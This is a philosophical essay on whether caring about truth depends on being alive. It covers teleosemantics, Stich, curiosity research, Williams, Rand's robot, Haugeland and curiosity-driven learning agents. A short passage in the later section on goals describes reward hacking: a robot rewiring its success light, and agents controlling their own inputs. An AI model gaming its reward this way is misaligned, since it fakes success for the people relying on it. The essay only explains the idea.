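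A third group, including Nishi Shah and Ralph Wedgwood, treat the aim as a metaphor for a commitment. Anyone who believes something is subject to the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, whatever she intends. Shah argues that this explains a difference between deliberate and unreflective belief. When a traveller asks herself whether to believe that her train is late, only evidence about the train seems relevant. When she isn't deliberating, wishful thinking can influence what she believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shah thinks an appeal to aims or functions cannot explain both facts. A tendency towards truth that is weak enough to allow wishful thinking is too weak to explain why only evidence counts in deliberation, while a stronger tendency would rule out wishful thinking. Shah explains the difference by arguing that a person who deliberates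 uses the concept of belief, which includes the norm. He and Velleman later proposed that automatic systems regulate most beliefs and that people apply the norm when they deliberate.

The choice between these readings affects whether truth as a standard depends on life. If the standard comes from selected functions, it doesn't apply to a being with no history of selection. On this view, Swampman could look at a glass of water and say "water" exactly as Davidson would, but he would have no true or false belief about it. Many defenders accept this, though they often count learning as a kind of selection. Swampman might then acquire beliefs in time, and a machine might acquire them through training. If the standard comes from commitments, it applies to any thinker that can make them. That probably excludes the frog, but Shah's argument doesn't require the thinker to be alive.

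### Useful falsehoods and failing hearts

Positive illusions are a problem for the biological reading. If selection favoured optimism because it keeps people's spirits up, a dying patient's belief that she will recover fulfils its function, so it is unclear why the belief should count as defective. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* mentions evolutionary theories on which belief aims at survival.

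Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the details of Millikan's theory can account for false beliefs that serve a function. One reply along these lines is that a patient who falsely believes she will recover takes comfort in the belief but also uses it to plan. She might rely on it when deciding whether to make a will, for instance, and plans based on a false belief are likely to go wrong. A critic could ask why planning, rather than comfort, should set the standard. The best answer is that the belief comforts her only because it means that she will recover. If Millikan is right, it has that meaning because of how such beliefs guide action when they are true, so its comforting effect depends on the function that makes truth the standard.

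It is harder to get from a failed function to a reason to do better. A failing heart is defective, but it is not at fault, and nobody thinks it ought to do better. Defenders of teleosemantics generally accept that the same is true of false representations. They regard functional norms as descriptions, and agree that a claim about function implies nothing about what anyone *ought* to do without a further premise.

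The further premise might be about something the person wants. A woman with a failing heart has a reason to see a doctor because she wants to live, and a traveller has a reason to check the platform because she wants to catch her train. This doesn't help with the gambler, whose losses seem to give him a reason to doubt his luck regardless of what he wants. A defender of the biological reading could say that his belief is defective but he has no reason to change it unless something he cares about depends on it. Those who find that absurd may prefer Shah's account, on which he has broken a commitment. But, as Shah's critics point out, people often recognise a norm without being moved by it, so the gambler could admit that his belief ought to be true and still do nothing about it.

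### Stich's challenge

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) doubts that truth is worth wanting at all. He imagines a genie who offers to change how people reason. One of the changes would give them more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most people would not find this change especially tempting once they understood what truth is.

Stich assumes that beliefs are states of the brain. Such a state is true or false only relative to some way of mapping brain states to ways the world could be. On the ordinary mapping, the belief a person expresses by saying "Thales drank water" is true if Thales drank H2O. On another mapping, it would be TRUE\* if he drank either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water. A great many mappings are possible, and Stich thinks people inherited theirs largely through cultural and historical accident. He therefore sees no reason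 to value truth for its own sake more than TRUTH\*.

He also denies that true beliefs are always the most useful. Suppose a traveller has a true belief about which platform her train leaves from, catches the train and dies when it derails. A false belief would have saved her life. Some mapping would count that false belief as correct while agreeing with the ordinary mapping wherever the truth is helpful. She would be better off with beliefs that were correct under that mapping than with true beliefs.

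Few philosophers have accepted Stich's conclusion. Miščević (1991) argues that it undermines itself, because if the truth of the claim that truth is worthless has good consequences, then truth matters in at least one case. Stich could reply that he recommends the claim as useful, not as true. But anyone deciding whether to accept it for that reason will want to know whether it is true that the claim is useful.

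The example of the derailed train also supports Stich less than it seems to. The traveller could arrange to have a false belief on the right day only if she knew that the train was going to derail, and then she could stay at home. The genie could choose her false beliefs for her, but she has no such help. Pursuing truth may therefore be her best policy, even if having a false belief would sometimes serve her better.

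Millikan's followers can deny that the ordinary mapping is an accident. People's thoughts about water have helped them survive because they were dealing with H2O, since nobody has ever drunk XYZ. The ordinary mapping therefore has a special role in explaining why those thoughts are useful. But Stich can accept this explanation and still ask why anyone should *value* the mapping, just as one can ask why a failed function should give anyone a reason.

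A more convincing reply is that people who care about truth are seldom thinking about mappings. A traveller who wonders whether it is true that her train leaves from platform 4 wants to know about the train, which would leave from the same platform even if she adopted a different mapping for her brain states. The oddity of the ordinary mapping therefore gives her no reason to stop caring about the answer. This explains why she cares about the truth on questions that already matter to her, but not why anyone would care about it on other questions.

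In a reply to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Stich makes the related point that a visitor to a culture that judged beliefs by their agreement with a sacred text could learn to apply its standard without caring about the results. Selected functions can similarly make truth the standard for belief without making any believer care about it. If Millikan is right, the frog's representation of the pellet is false even if the frog never notices and wouldn't mind if it did. The scientist who tests her own theory, by contrast, treats the possibility that it is false as a reason to act. The function of her beliefs doesn't explain why she does this, just as the function of the heart doesn't explain why people go to the doctor.

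## How truth comes to be wanted for its own sake

A scientist might test a theory out of curiosity, even though she could comfortably go on believing it untested. She might also test it because she grew up among people who depended on one another's word, and learned from them to care whether what she believes and says is true. Either motive could have developed because truth is useful, and then persisted even when it isn't.

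### Curiosity

A thirsty animal needs to find out where water is, so its interest in information may just be an interest in water. To tell the two apart, experimenters offer animals information that they cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave macaque monkeys drinks of water that varied in size. The monkeys preferred to see a sign that revealed the size of the next drink, although their choice did not affect the size. The brain cells that signalled how much water to expect also signalled that information was coming.

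*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version with three options. The first always led to a clear sign, the second did so half the time, and the third never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first option to the second, and preferred the second to the third. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that animals place an intrinsic value on information. Some animals, including birds, give up part of a reward to find out about it early.

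The monkeys may simply have enjoyed looking forward to a big drink, though. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* outlines such an explanation by Iigaya and colleagues. Suppose a woman has an even chance of a prize, and would get 10 units of pleasure from the wait if she knew the prize was coming. If she didn't know, she might enjoy the wait half as much, at 5 units. Finding out early would give her 10 units half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 5, so she would have no reason to ask. But Iigaya and colleagues propose that surprise intensifies anticipation. If good news raised her pleasure from 10 units to 14, finding out early would average 7. She would then want the news for the pleasure it brings rather than because she values knowing.

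These explanations are hard to separate in experiments with rewards. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, monkeys want advance information more when the outcome is more uncertain and when the information comes sooner. An animal that values the end of uncertainty would behave this way, but so would one that enjoys a bigger surprise and more time to savour it. In *The value of what's to come*, people chose between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret" before waits of up to 40 seconds. They also preferred to find out, which the paper attributes to the pleasure of anticipation.

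Trivia questions are a better test, because the answer brings no drink or prize. In 2009 Min Jeong Kang and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read such questions. The caudate nucleus, a region that also responds when people expect rewards, was more active when people were more curious. *The Neural Markers of Perceptual Uncertainty/Curiosity*, from 2025, says this suggests that curiosity creates an expectation of reward. Kang and colleagues also found that people would spend scarce tokens, or wait, to get the answers they were most curious about.

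People also remember more when they are curious. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, 23 people later recalled 63 per cent of the answers they had been very curious about and 40 per cent of the others. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment in which Gruber and colleagues showed people unrelated faces while they waited for answers to questions. People remembered the faces better when they were curious about the question. *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* (2025) found that curiosity helped younger and older adults remember which photograph's story they had learned, but did not help them recognise the pairs of photographs they had seen. Memory is poor evidence of why somebody wanted an answer, since people also remember things they expect to need.

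In 2020 Johnny Lau, Kou Murayama and colleagues tested whether people would risk an electric shock for knowledge. They showed people magic tricks, for example, and offered them gambles in which they might learn the secret or might get a shock. Hungry people could take similar gambles for food. Many people accepted the risk for a secret that was no use to them. Activity in the striatum, the part of the brain that includes the caudate, rose when people accepted a gamble for either knowledge or food.

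Overlapping brain activity does not prove that knowledge is rewarding in the way food is. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found activity in much the same regions when people chose to look at images of death and violence, but warns against concluding that the choice was rewarding, because these regions take part in many psychological processes. The gambles are better evidence, because people risk a shock when they want to know how a trick works, and the knowledge would serve no obvious further goal.

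### Unwelcome news

People also sometimes prefer not to know things. In 2017 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero reported surveys in Germany and Spain that asked people whether they would want to know about future events in their lives, such as when their partner would die. Between 85 and 90 per cent did not want to know about bad events, and 40 to 70 per cent did not want to know about good ones. Only about 1 per cent wanted to know about all of the events.

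These surveys make it less likely that the monkeys' preference reveals a general love of information. If people mostly want to hear about good things, much of what looks like an interest in knowing may be an interest in feeling good. But people could value knowledge for its own sake and still avoid bad news, because dread can outweigh their interest in knowing, just as someone who loves music for its own sake may leave a concert that hurts her ears.

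People are also curious about bad outcomes. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports experiments with lotteries in which people could win or lose. People were more curious when the outcome was more uncertain, for losses as well as gains. The pleasure of looking forward to a reward therefore cannot fully explain curiosity, since nobody enjoys looking forward to a loss. Uncertainty also made people less happy, so the researchers suggested, as a hypothesis for future work, that curiosity is an urge to escape an unpleasant state.

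If that is right, a curious person may want the answer only to stop feeling uncomfortable, which would make her interest in it instrumental. A pill that cured her curiosity would then serve her just as well as the answer. That seems wrong for at least some people. Someone who has read most of a detective story and badly wants to know who did it would feel cheated by the pill. Her discomfort may explain why the desire is so pressing, but she wants the answer itself.

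### Doubt, surprise and certainty

Curiosity still falls short of the scientist's concern for truth, because a wrong answer satisfies it as well as a right one if the person believes it. If someone wonders what the capital of Australia is and is told that it is Sydney, she stops wondering. She did want the truth, since she would start wondering again if she discovered the mistake, but her curiosity gives her no reason to check the answer.

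She will reconsider the question only if something prompts her to, such as surprise at seeing Canberra marked as the capital on a map, or a nagging doubt about whoever told her. A feeling of certainty tends to keep her from reconsidering. Philosophers call surprise, doubt and certainty of this kind *epistemic feelings*, and they disagree about whether these feelings are about one's own thinking or about the world.

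The dispute is often about experiments in which a monkey earns food by judging whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and can press another key to skip a trial. Monkeys tend to skip the hard trials. The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that the monkey's feeling of doubt evaluates its own attempt to tell the patterns apart, even though it has no concept of perceiving or believing. Peter Carruthers replies that the feeling is about the two answer keys. On his account, the monkey wants the food but is only weakly inclined to judge the pattern dense, so it feels uneasy about pressing "dense", as it would about stepping onto a thin branch. Similarly, he holds that a curious animal can want to know what is behind a door without thinking about its own ignorance.

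If Carruthers is right, an animal could be curious without any idea of truth. Its curiosity would still be similar to much human curiosity, since an astronomer who wonders why a comet is late is thinking about the comet, not her beliefs. But to distrust one of her beliefs, she has to think about it *as* a belief, and one she may hold for bad reasons, such as having defended it for ten years. Proust thinks the monkey has a simple version of this ability, while Carruthers thinks nothing in the experiment shows that it does.

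### Williams on pooling information

Other people can have reason to want her to check her answer even when she is satisfied with it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams uses this fact to explain why people value truth for its own sake. He imagines a small society that has a language but no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so each sees things that the others need to know about, such as a herd of deer or a flooded path. They do best if they pool what they know, which requires both *Accuracy*, taking care to form true beliefs, and *Sincerity*, saying what one believes.

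Much of the benefit of these qualities goes to other people. Suppose ten people each search a different part of a valley. When one of them honestly reports what she finds, each of the other nine gains 1 unit, and she loses 2 because they share her find. If all ten are honest, each gains 9 and loses 2, a net gain of 7. But anyone who keeps her own find secret while the others are honest gains 9. If they are honest only when they benefit from it, nobody will report anything and they will all gain nothing.

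Williams concludes that the members of this society must value Accuracy and Sincerity for their own sake and be "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded." Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, compares this with a taste for sweet fruit. If people stopped liking fruit, they could still eat it for their health. But if they stopped valuing truthfulness for its own sake and told the truth only when it was useful, nobody could rely on them, and truthfulness would lose much of its usefulness.

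Queloz acknowledges that a society could in principle get the same result by systematically rewarding people for being truthful. Science may seem to do this already. Williams cites James Watson, who admitted that he and Francis Crick worked on the structure of DNA partly to win a Nobel Prize and to beat Linus Pauling. Williams argues that the desire for fame does no harm if scientists become famous for having found the truth. But that requires other scientists to judge the work honestly, and if they are also after rewards, somebody has to judge them. Rewards can therefore produce much of this truthfulness, but probably not all of it.

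The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that explaining what truthfulness is for can only show that it is useful. Queloz answers that, for Williams, something is an intrinsic good if people need to treat it as one and can make sense of doing so, for instance by connecting it with honour or with freedom from manipulation. McGinn might still doubt that truthfulness *deserves* to be valued this way, but Williams offers a plausible account of how people come to value it, which is a separate question.

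He insists that his story is not a history of early humans. It explains why a society needs people who value truth for its own sake, but not how a society comes to have them. A person cannot decide to value truth for its own sake because doing so would be useful, since she would then be valuing it for its usefulness. She needs an upbringing or a culture that gives her other reasons to admire honesty.

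A good informant also need not want to know the truth for its own sake. A messenger could carefully report the enemy's position and have no interest in the war. Williams accepts that wanting truth for its own sake is a further development, in which satisfying one's curiosity comes to count as a reward for inquiry. Even so, Accuracy provides a guard against one's own wishes, which curiosity lacks. A person who seriously wants to know whether something is so, on Williams's definition, wants to believe it if it is true and to believe the opposite if it is false, so she needs this guard. He gives the example of a mother who wishes that her son had survived a crash and ends up believing that he did. The people in his story have wishes to resist, unlike artificial satellites, which also gather and transmit information reliably.

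### Frankfurt on loving truth

In *On Truth*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that societies and individuals need a great many truths to flourish. People need true beliefs about what to eat, where to live and whom to trust, and he thinks that indifference to truth "would quickly prove fatal." This gives a person an instrumental reason to want truth. To explain why she would *love* it, Frankfurt turns to Baruch Spinoza, in a passage that Philosophy News reproduces. The argument below combines that passage with the conclusion reported in The New Republic's *Book Review*.

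1. Every individual strives to stay alive and to become more fully what it is.
2. An increase in its power to do so feels like joy.
3. People cannot help loving whatever they recognise as a cause of their joy.
4. Truth increases their power to live according to their nature.
5. So people who recognise this cannot help loving truth.

This argument ties the love of truth to life more closely than any other in this section, because it relies on both a striving to survive and a feeling of joy. A reviewer for Metapsychology found the details hard to follow and thought it odd that Spinoza defines love as simply joy together with the idea of its cause. That definition does leave out a lot, since a man may feel joy whenever his rich uncle sends him money, and know who sent it, without loving his uncle.

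It is also unclear why someone should love *truth* and not just the truths that help him. Frankfurt says that he means truth as a characteristic of many individual propositions. Some of those propositions give people more power to live, and others take it away. Spinoza defines hatred as sadness with the idea of an external cause, so by the same reasoning a patient should hate the truth that she is dying. Frankfurt could reply that she needs to be able to recognise truths in general, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will help. That is a good but instrumental reason to want a reliable mind, and it no longer applies once she knows that a particular truth will only harm her.

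Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that those who love life will love truth. Others might come to love truth in another way.

### Truths that ruin people

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus begins to investigate a murder because Thebes will suffer from a plague until he finds the killer. When the evidence points to his own birth, his wife Jocasta begs him to stop, but he insists on finding out who he is. He learns that he has killed his father and married his mother. It is hard to believe that he was still inquiring for his own survival or happiness when he refused to stop.

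Risking harm to learn a truth does not always show that a person wants it for its own sake. In 1885 Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, infected himself with material from a patient's wart to learn how the disease begins. He kept notes on his symptoms and died within six weeks. He may have wanted the knowledge for its own sake, or mainly to help patients.

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that usefulness could not explain a commitment to "truth at any price", because believing falsehoods is so often more useful. In a passage Williams quotes, he concludes that anyone with this commitment stands "on moral ground". He is right about what the person is thinking, but usefulness could still explain how she came to think it. If Williams is right about pooling information, the useful motive is precisely one that does not depend on whether the truth will be useful in a given case. Curiosity could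 likewise have spread because it usually helped, as the reed warbler's urge to feed whatever is in its nest did, and still lead a few people to disaster.

So the example of Oedipus refutes the claim that people want truth only because it helps them survive, but their desire for it could still have begun that way. That origin would not settle whether Oedipus should have listened to Jocasta. Jenkins (2012), in *Nietzsche's Questions Concerning Will to Truth*, similarly separates the question of what in us wants truth from the question of what justifies wanting it, and argues that Nietzsche's answer to the first does not suggest even a provisional answer to the second.

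A defender of the biological account can also cite Oedipus as an example, since the account says that only a being for which things can go badly values anything, and things go very badly for him. But having so much to lose explains only why he needs courage to keep inquiring. It does not explain why he wants to know. An inquirer with nothing to lose would not need his courage, and it is not obvious that she would be less interested in the answer.

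## Whether goals other than survival can support a concern for truth

Every animal has something to lose, so anyone asking whether a being with nothing to lose could care about truth has to imagine one. Ayn Rand imagined such a machine to argue that it would have no values.

### Rand's robot

Rand defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep." In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, she imagines an immortal robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She concludes that it could have no interests, goals or values, since nothing could help or threaten it. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* reconstructs her argument in four steps.

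1. Things are valuable only *for* particular entities.
2. Something is valuable for an entity only if the entity faces alternatives.
3. Nothing that isn't alive faces alternatives.
4. So values exist only for living things.

The robot example supports at most the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* points out that it shows only that an indestructible thing has no values, not that a nonliving thing has none. Real robots break down. Rand says that matter cannot cease to exist, whereas a life can. But a melted-down robot is gone even though its metal remains, just as a dead organism is gone even though its chemicals remain.

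Moen (2012) argues in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* that being destructible is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values. A robot that had to act to avoid destruction but felt nothing would have no values, while an indestructible robot with human emotions would have a reason not to burn down its own house. Moen says that even if feelings evolved to keep animals alive and would be useless to an immortal being, it could still have them. He also argues that a patient has a good reason to pay $5 for an anaesthetic even if it makes no difference to her survival or the result of the operation. Wanting to know something can also give a person a reason to act that doesn't depend on survival, as when a mathematician who will be executed at noon tomorrow spends tonight trying to finish a proof.

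Moen replaces survival with feeling, but the Vulcan astronomer may not need feeling either. Robert Nozick's criticism of Rand doesn't rely on feeling. According to a hostile summary, Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), he asked whether somebody could program a machine to value things that do not affect it. He also asked why the robot couldn't read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find the arguments convincing and act on them. Harry Binswanger, a defender of Rand, addressed this question in a 1977 letter to Nozick, later published on the blog Check Your Premises.

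Binswanger imagines that the robot gathers stones into piles and also leaves footprints. He asks what makes the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect, if we ignore what its designers wanted. He thinks a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, partly because only the pumping benefits the organism. Nothing benefits the robot, so he concludes that its actions have effects but no goals.

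The piles also differ from the footprints in how the robot responds to interference. It collects the stones again if someone scatters them and goes around anything that blocks its path, but it does nothing if someone sweeps away its footprints. The piles are therefore its goal, at least in the thin sense in which a steady temperature is a thermostat's goal. Binswanger could fairly answer that the robot still doesn't *value* the piles, because the outcome makes no difference to it. But if "makes no difference to it" means "does not affect its survival", he is assuming what he set out to prove. A dying woman can want her children to be happy after her death, although their happiness cannot affect her survival.

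Binswanger also says that nobody has any time to spare from survival, because every pursuit uses energy and so either helps a person's life or harms it. On his view, only what helps it is a value, whatever the person wants, so the truth about Oedipus's birth was not a value for Oedipus. This view may be defensible as a claim about what people *should* want, but it doesn't rule out caring about a truth that doesn't help one's life, as Oedipus seems to have done.

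Rand's robot could not care about truth, because nothing can change it in any respect. It could not learn that a comet was late, let alone give up a theory. Suppose instead that nothing could damage the robot but its beliefs could change. It could then predict the comet's return, get the date wrong and look for its mistake. It would face the alternative of being right or wrong, although neither would hurt it. It might not care which, but its inability to die would no longer be an obvious reason to think it didn't.

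Nozick had another objection, which applies even if only living things can value anything. If nobody ever got cancer, nobody would value a cure for it, but that doesn't make cancer valuable. Similarly, life could be necessary for caring about truth without being the purpose of caring about it. Rand's argument therefore fails to establish that life is constitutively necessary. This failure doesn't affect the historical claim, since every valuer she could point to was an organism, or the question of how hard it would be to build one that wasn't.

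### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland thought the problem with artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn." According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, his view was that computers have no sense of self and so no sense that an experience might enlarge or diminish that self.

Haugeland applied the idea to science in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A scientific theory rules out some results that a careful experiment might produce, so theory and experiment can conflict. Haugeland holds that a person who did not care about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Usually, caring means working on the problem until theory and observation agree. Sometimes nothing works, and the scientist has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.

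Haugeland's view fits a scientist testing her own theory better than Rand's argument does. If the theory fails, she may lose ten years' work and some of her idea of who she is, but her survival is not at risk. She has this much at stake only because she committed herself to the theory. The biological account explains an organism's ability to value anything by what it already has at stake, whereas in Haugeland's example the commitment comes first and creates much of what is at stake.

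Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do *reckoning*, and contrasts it with *judgment*, which requires commitment to the world itself. Suppose a map shows a bridge that has collapsed. A navigation program that only reckons will keep directing drivers across it. A driver stops at the river because she knows the map is wrong if it doesn't match the road. Programmers could add an exception for this bridge, but a system with judgment would treat any of its representations as wrong if it didn't match the world. Judgment, as described here, requires a system to tell the map from the road and care about the difference, but it doesn't require a metabolism.

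Haugeland was nevertheless confident that computers could not take responsibility for what they believe and do. He argued that a person can refuse to follow a rule, for instance on grounds of conscience, but a machine cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. His reply to the philosopher John Searle in the same interview weakens this argument. Searle had argued that computers do not understand language, because a person could follow rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland replied that nobody expected the part that follows the rules to understand Chinese, only the system as a whole. By the same reasoning, a system might be able to refuse an instruction even though its processor cannot, just as people can refuse to do things even though a single nerve cell cannot refuse to fire.

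Haugeland would reply that conscience is not a rule with a higher priority, a suggestion he calls absurd. He may be right, but he would still have to show that no arrangement of machinery could produce conscience, since some arrangement of nerve cells does.

Part of Haugeland's case against the older kind of AI is out of date. His example was translating "The box was in the pen", which requires knowing that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, though the box might be tiny if the previous sentence mentioned microfilm. He called the results of a generation's work on this problem dismal. Language models now usually cope with such sentences. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that giving a damn is still a condition of real understanding. If so, a system can choose the right meaning of "pen" without understanding the sentence, and failures to choose it were never good evidence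 for Haugeland's view.

Commitment of some kind is plausibly a necessary part of caring about truth, because someone who was never prepared to revise a belief could hardly care whether it was true. Showing that commitment requires life takes another argument. One candidate is that only a being with limited time can commit itself, because only such a being gives something up when it chooses. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland and Martin Heidegger to suggest that a greater sensitivity to limits, including limits of time, might eventually make computers give a damn. But an immortal astronomer would also have to give something up, such as her belief that a comet was a ball of ice when she found out that it was a rock.

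### How an inquirer decides what to look into

Even a committed inquirer cannot investigate everything. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Heylighen, who takes this estimate from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, notes that it exceeds the number of particles in the universe. If a writer chooses each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, and outside games and texts nobody can even list the possibilities.

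A mind that tried to describe the whole situation before deciding what mattered would never get to the decision, which is one version of the *frame problem*. Heylighen concludes that values have to act as filters from the start. For example, a thirsty antelope notices a patch of green in the distance and ignores the pebbles under its feet.

The argument is convincing if "values" means systematic preferences. It applies even to people who want truth for its own sake. There are endless truths about a single beach, and a person who wanted truth but had no preference among truths would have no reason to study a comet before the grains of sand. Caring about truth for its own sake therefore also requires particular interests.

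But those interests don't have to come from a need to survive. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. It learned from those games which moves were worth examining, and it then won a match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is unusually tidy, because its rules specify every legal move and settle who has won. But he also holds that language models, without any drive to survive, deal with much less tidy questions by absorbing people's preferences from text. If he is right, survival is neither constitutively nor practically necessary for telling what is relevant. It may still be historically necessary, because the people who wrote the texts were alive. In addition, a filter that evolved for survival favours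 whatever matters to survival, which comets seldom do, so someone who studies comets needs interests that go beyond that filter, wherever those interests came from.

### Why most goals need true beliefs

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that almost any goal gives a person a reason to value truth. People have to work out which actions would achieve their goals, and they will usually do this badly if their beliefs are false. Even someone who wants to avoid learning how a film ends needs to know which of her friends have seen it.

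Kornblith uses this argument against Stich. To choose beliefs for their usefulness, a person must find out which beliefs would serve her, and she needs a mind that can judge this correctly. The argument does not depend on her goal being survival.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a mathematical result in 1967 that supports part of Kornblith's claim. Suppose a person must choose an action *a* without knowing which state *s* the world is in. She can choose now, or first look at some free evidence, which will give one of several results *e*. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the action would be for her in that state, then

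max over *a* of Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ Σₑ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing now, and the right side is the expected value of looking first. Looking first cannot lower the expected value, because she could always ignore the result. It raises the expected value whenever some possible result would give her a good reason to choose differently.

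Suppose a prize is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and someone may open only one box. Without more information, she should open A, and she wins 60 per cent of the time. A free test identifies the correct box 90 per cent of the time, wherever the prize is.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability that the named box has the prize |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93 |
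| "B" | 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86 |

She should open whichever box the test indicates, which gives her a 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9 chance of winning. The calculation would be the same for a hungry rat, a stamp collector or a program with no needs. The seeds in the valley benefited from their forecast for a similar reason, but they gained descendants instead of a prize.

Good's theorem assumes that she will interpret the result correctly, and that looking affects her only by improving her choice. If she would rather be surprised, learning where the prize is can spoil the surprise. Looking could also do harm if the organiser moved the prize whenever somebody used the test.

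### Where those goals stop needing truth

If the test isn't free, it may not be worth having. It raises her chance of winning by 0.3, so if the prize is worth £100 to her and each pound matters equally to her, she should pay at most £30 for the test.

Even a free test can be useless. Suppose the prize is in A with probability 0.95. If the test indicates B, the probability that the prize is in A falls only to about 0.68, so she should still open A. Since no result can change her choice, she has no practical reason to look at the result, or to find out who made the boxes or what kind of wood they are. If she had a final concern for truth, she might still want to know these things.

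A goal can also be met without the result it was meant to produce. Suppose engineers build a robot whose goal is to make a light come on, and they connect the light to a sensor that detects the prize. If the robot can rewire the light, it no longer needs to find the right box, a shortcut researchers call *reward hacking*. The robot would still need accurate information about the wires, as Kornblith's argument implies, but it would no longer have a reason to find out where the prize was.

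In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered ideal agents that could use a device to control their own inputs. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the device to give itself the inputs it was rewarded for. An agent whose only goal was knowledge would not use it this way, since it would learn nothing from inputs it had chosen itself.

An antelope that only feels as if it has drunk will die of thirst, so survival may seem a safer goal than feeling. This is probably the best argument for the practical importance of life, but it doesn't establish what antelopes want. An antelope might want only the feeling of having drunk, as the zebrafish seemed to want only the feeling from cocaine.

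A goal can also be about the world without being about survival. A mother who wants her children to be happy would not accept cheerful forged letters as a substitute for their happiness. Engineers may find it hard to give a machine such a goal and to prevent it from accepting false evidence of success instead. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make survival part of caring about the world.

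Kornblith's argument and Good's theorem show that survival isn't constitutively necessary for an *instrumental* concern for truth. Neither shows the same for a final concern. A final concern might develop from an instrumental one, as in Williams's story about pooling information. Machines that relied on one another's reports might also need to be truthful whether or not it benefited them, even if none of them needed to survive. But needing this disposition would not by itself give it to them.

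### Artificial curiosity

Programmers can also reward a machine directly for seeking information. In one common method, a program learns to predict what will happen after each of its actions and receives a reward equal to the size of its prediction error. It therefore learns to go where its predictions fail. As its predictions improve, familiar places stop producing rewards, and the program moves on.

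In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this method in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. They gave the agents no reward for winning or scoring points. In many games the agents scored well anyway, because making progress was a good way to see something new. One agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both sides in the tennis game *Pong*, they learned to keep the ball in play instead of trying to win.

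The agents also learned to stay alive. Dying usually sent an agent back to the start of the game, where it could already predict what would happen, so dying brought little reward. The agents avoided death because surviving led to new information, which reverses the biological account that animals seek information because it helps them survive.

The method has a well-known weakness, which Burda and colleagues showed by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel to bring up a random picture. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the television kept producing reward. Agents took far longer to find the end of the maze, though some eventually did.

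Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors can go wrong. Suppose the agent predicts a coin toss as a number, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and its reward is the square of its error. Its best prediction is 0.5, so it gets a reward of 0.25 on every toss, however long it practises. If a door always opens on the same room, the agent soon predicts the room perfectly and gets no reward for opening the door again, so it will end up tossing the coin forever.

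Researchers have found several remedies, some older than the experiment.

- **Reward improvement.** In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for getting better at predicting, not for being wrong. Nobody gets better at predicting a fair coin, so the coin soon earns nothing.
- **Reward disagreement.** In 2019 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained several predictors at once and rewarded the agent for going where they disagreed. With enough tosses, all of them predict 0.5 for the coin, and the reward disappears. They still disagree about rooms that the agent has not explored.
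- **Reward unfamiliarity.** In a second paper from 2018, Burda and colleagues gave the agent a different task, which was to predict how a fixed, randomly generated network would respond to what it saw. The same picture always produces the same response, so chance no longer makes the task impossible. The agent beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are hard to find. But a screen that kept showing new pictures could still distract it.

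These programs show that survival isn't necessary in practice for exploration or for learning from it. They are weaker evidence about a concern for truth, because someone who thinks valuing requires feeling or commitment can accept every result and still deny that the agents cared about anything. Living people also wrote the rewards, so the programs' design depended on life.

Rewarding improvement comes closest to the scientist's motive, because the agent gains only when its predictions become more accurate, and it needs no further use for them. But its goal still differs from the scientist's, because if it could erase what it had learned about a room, it could earn the same reward again by relearning it. An astronomer who wanted to know why a comet was late would not choose to forget the answer so that she could enjoy finding it again.

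## Artificial agents built with needs of their own

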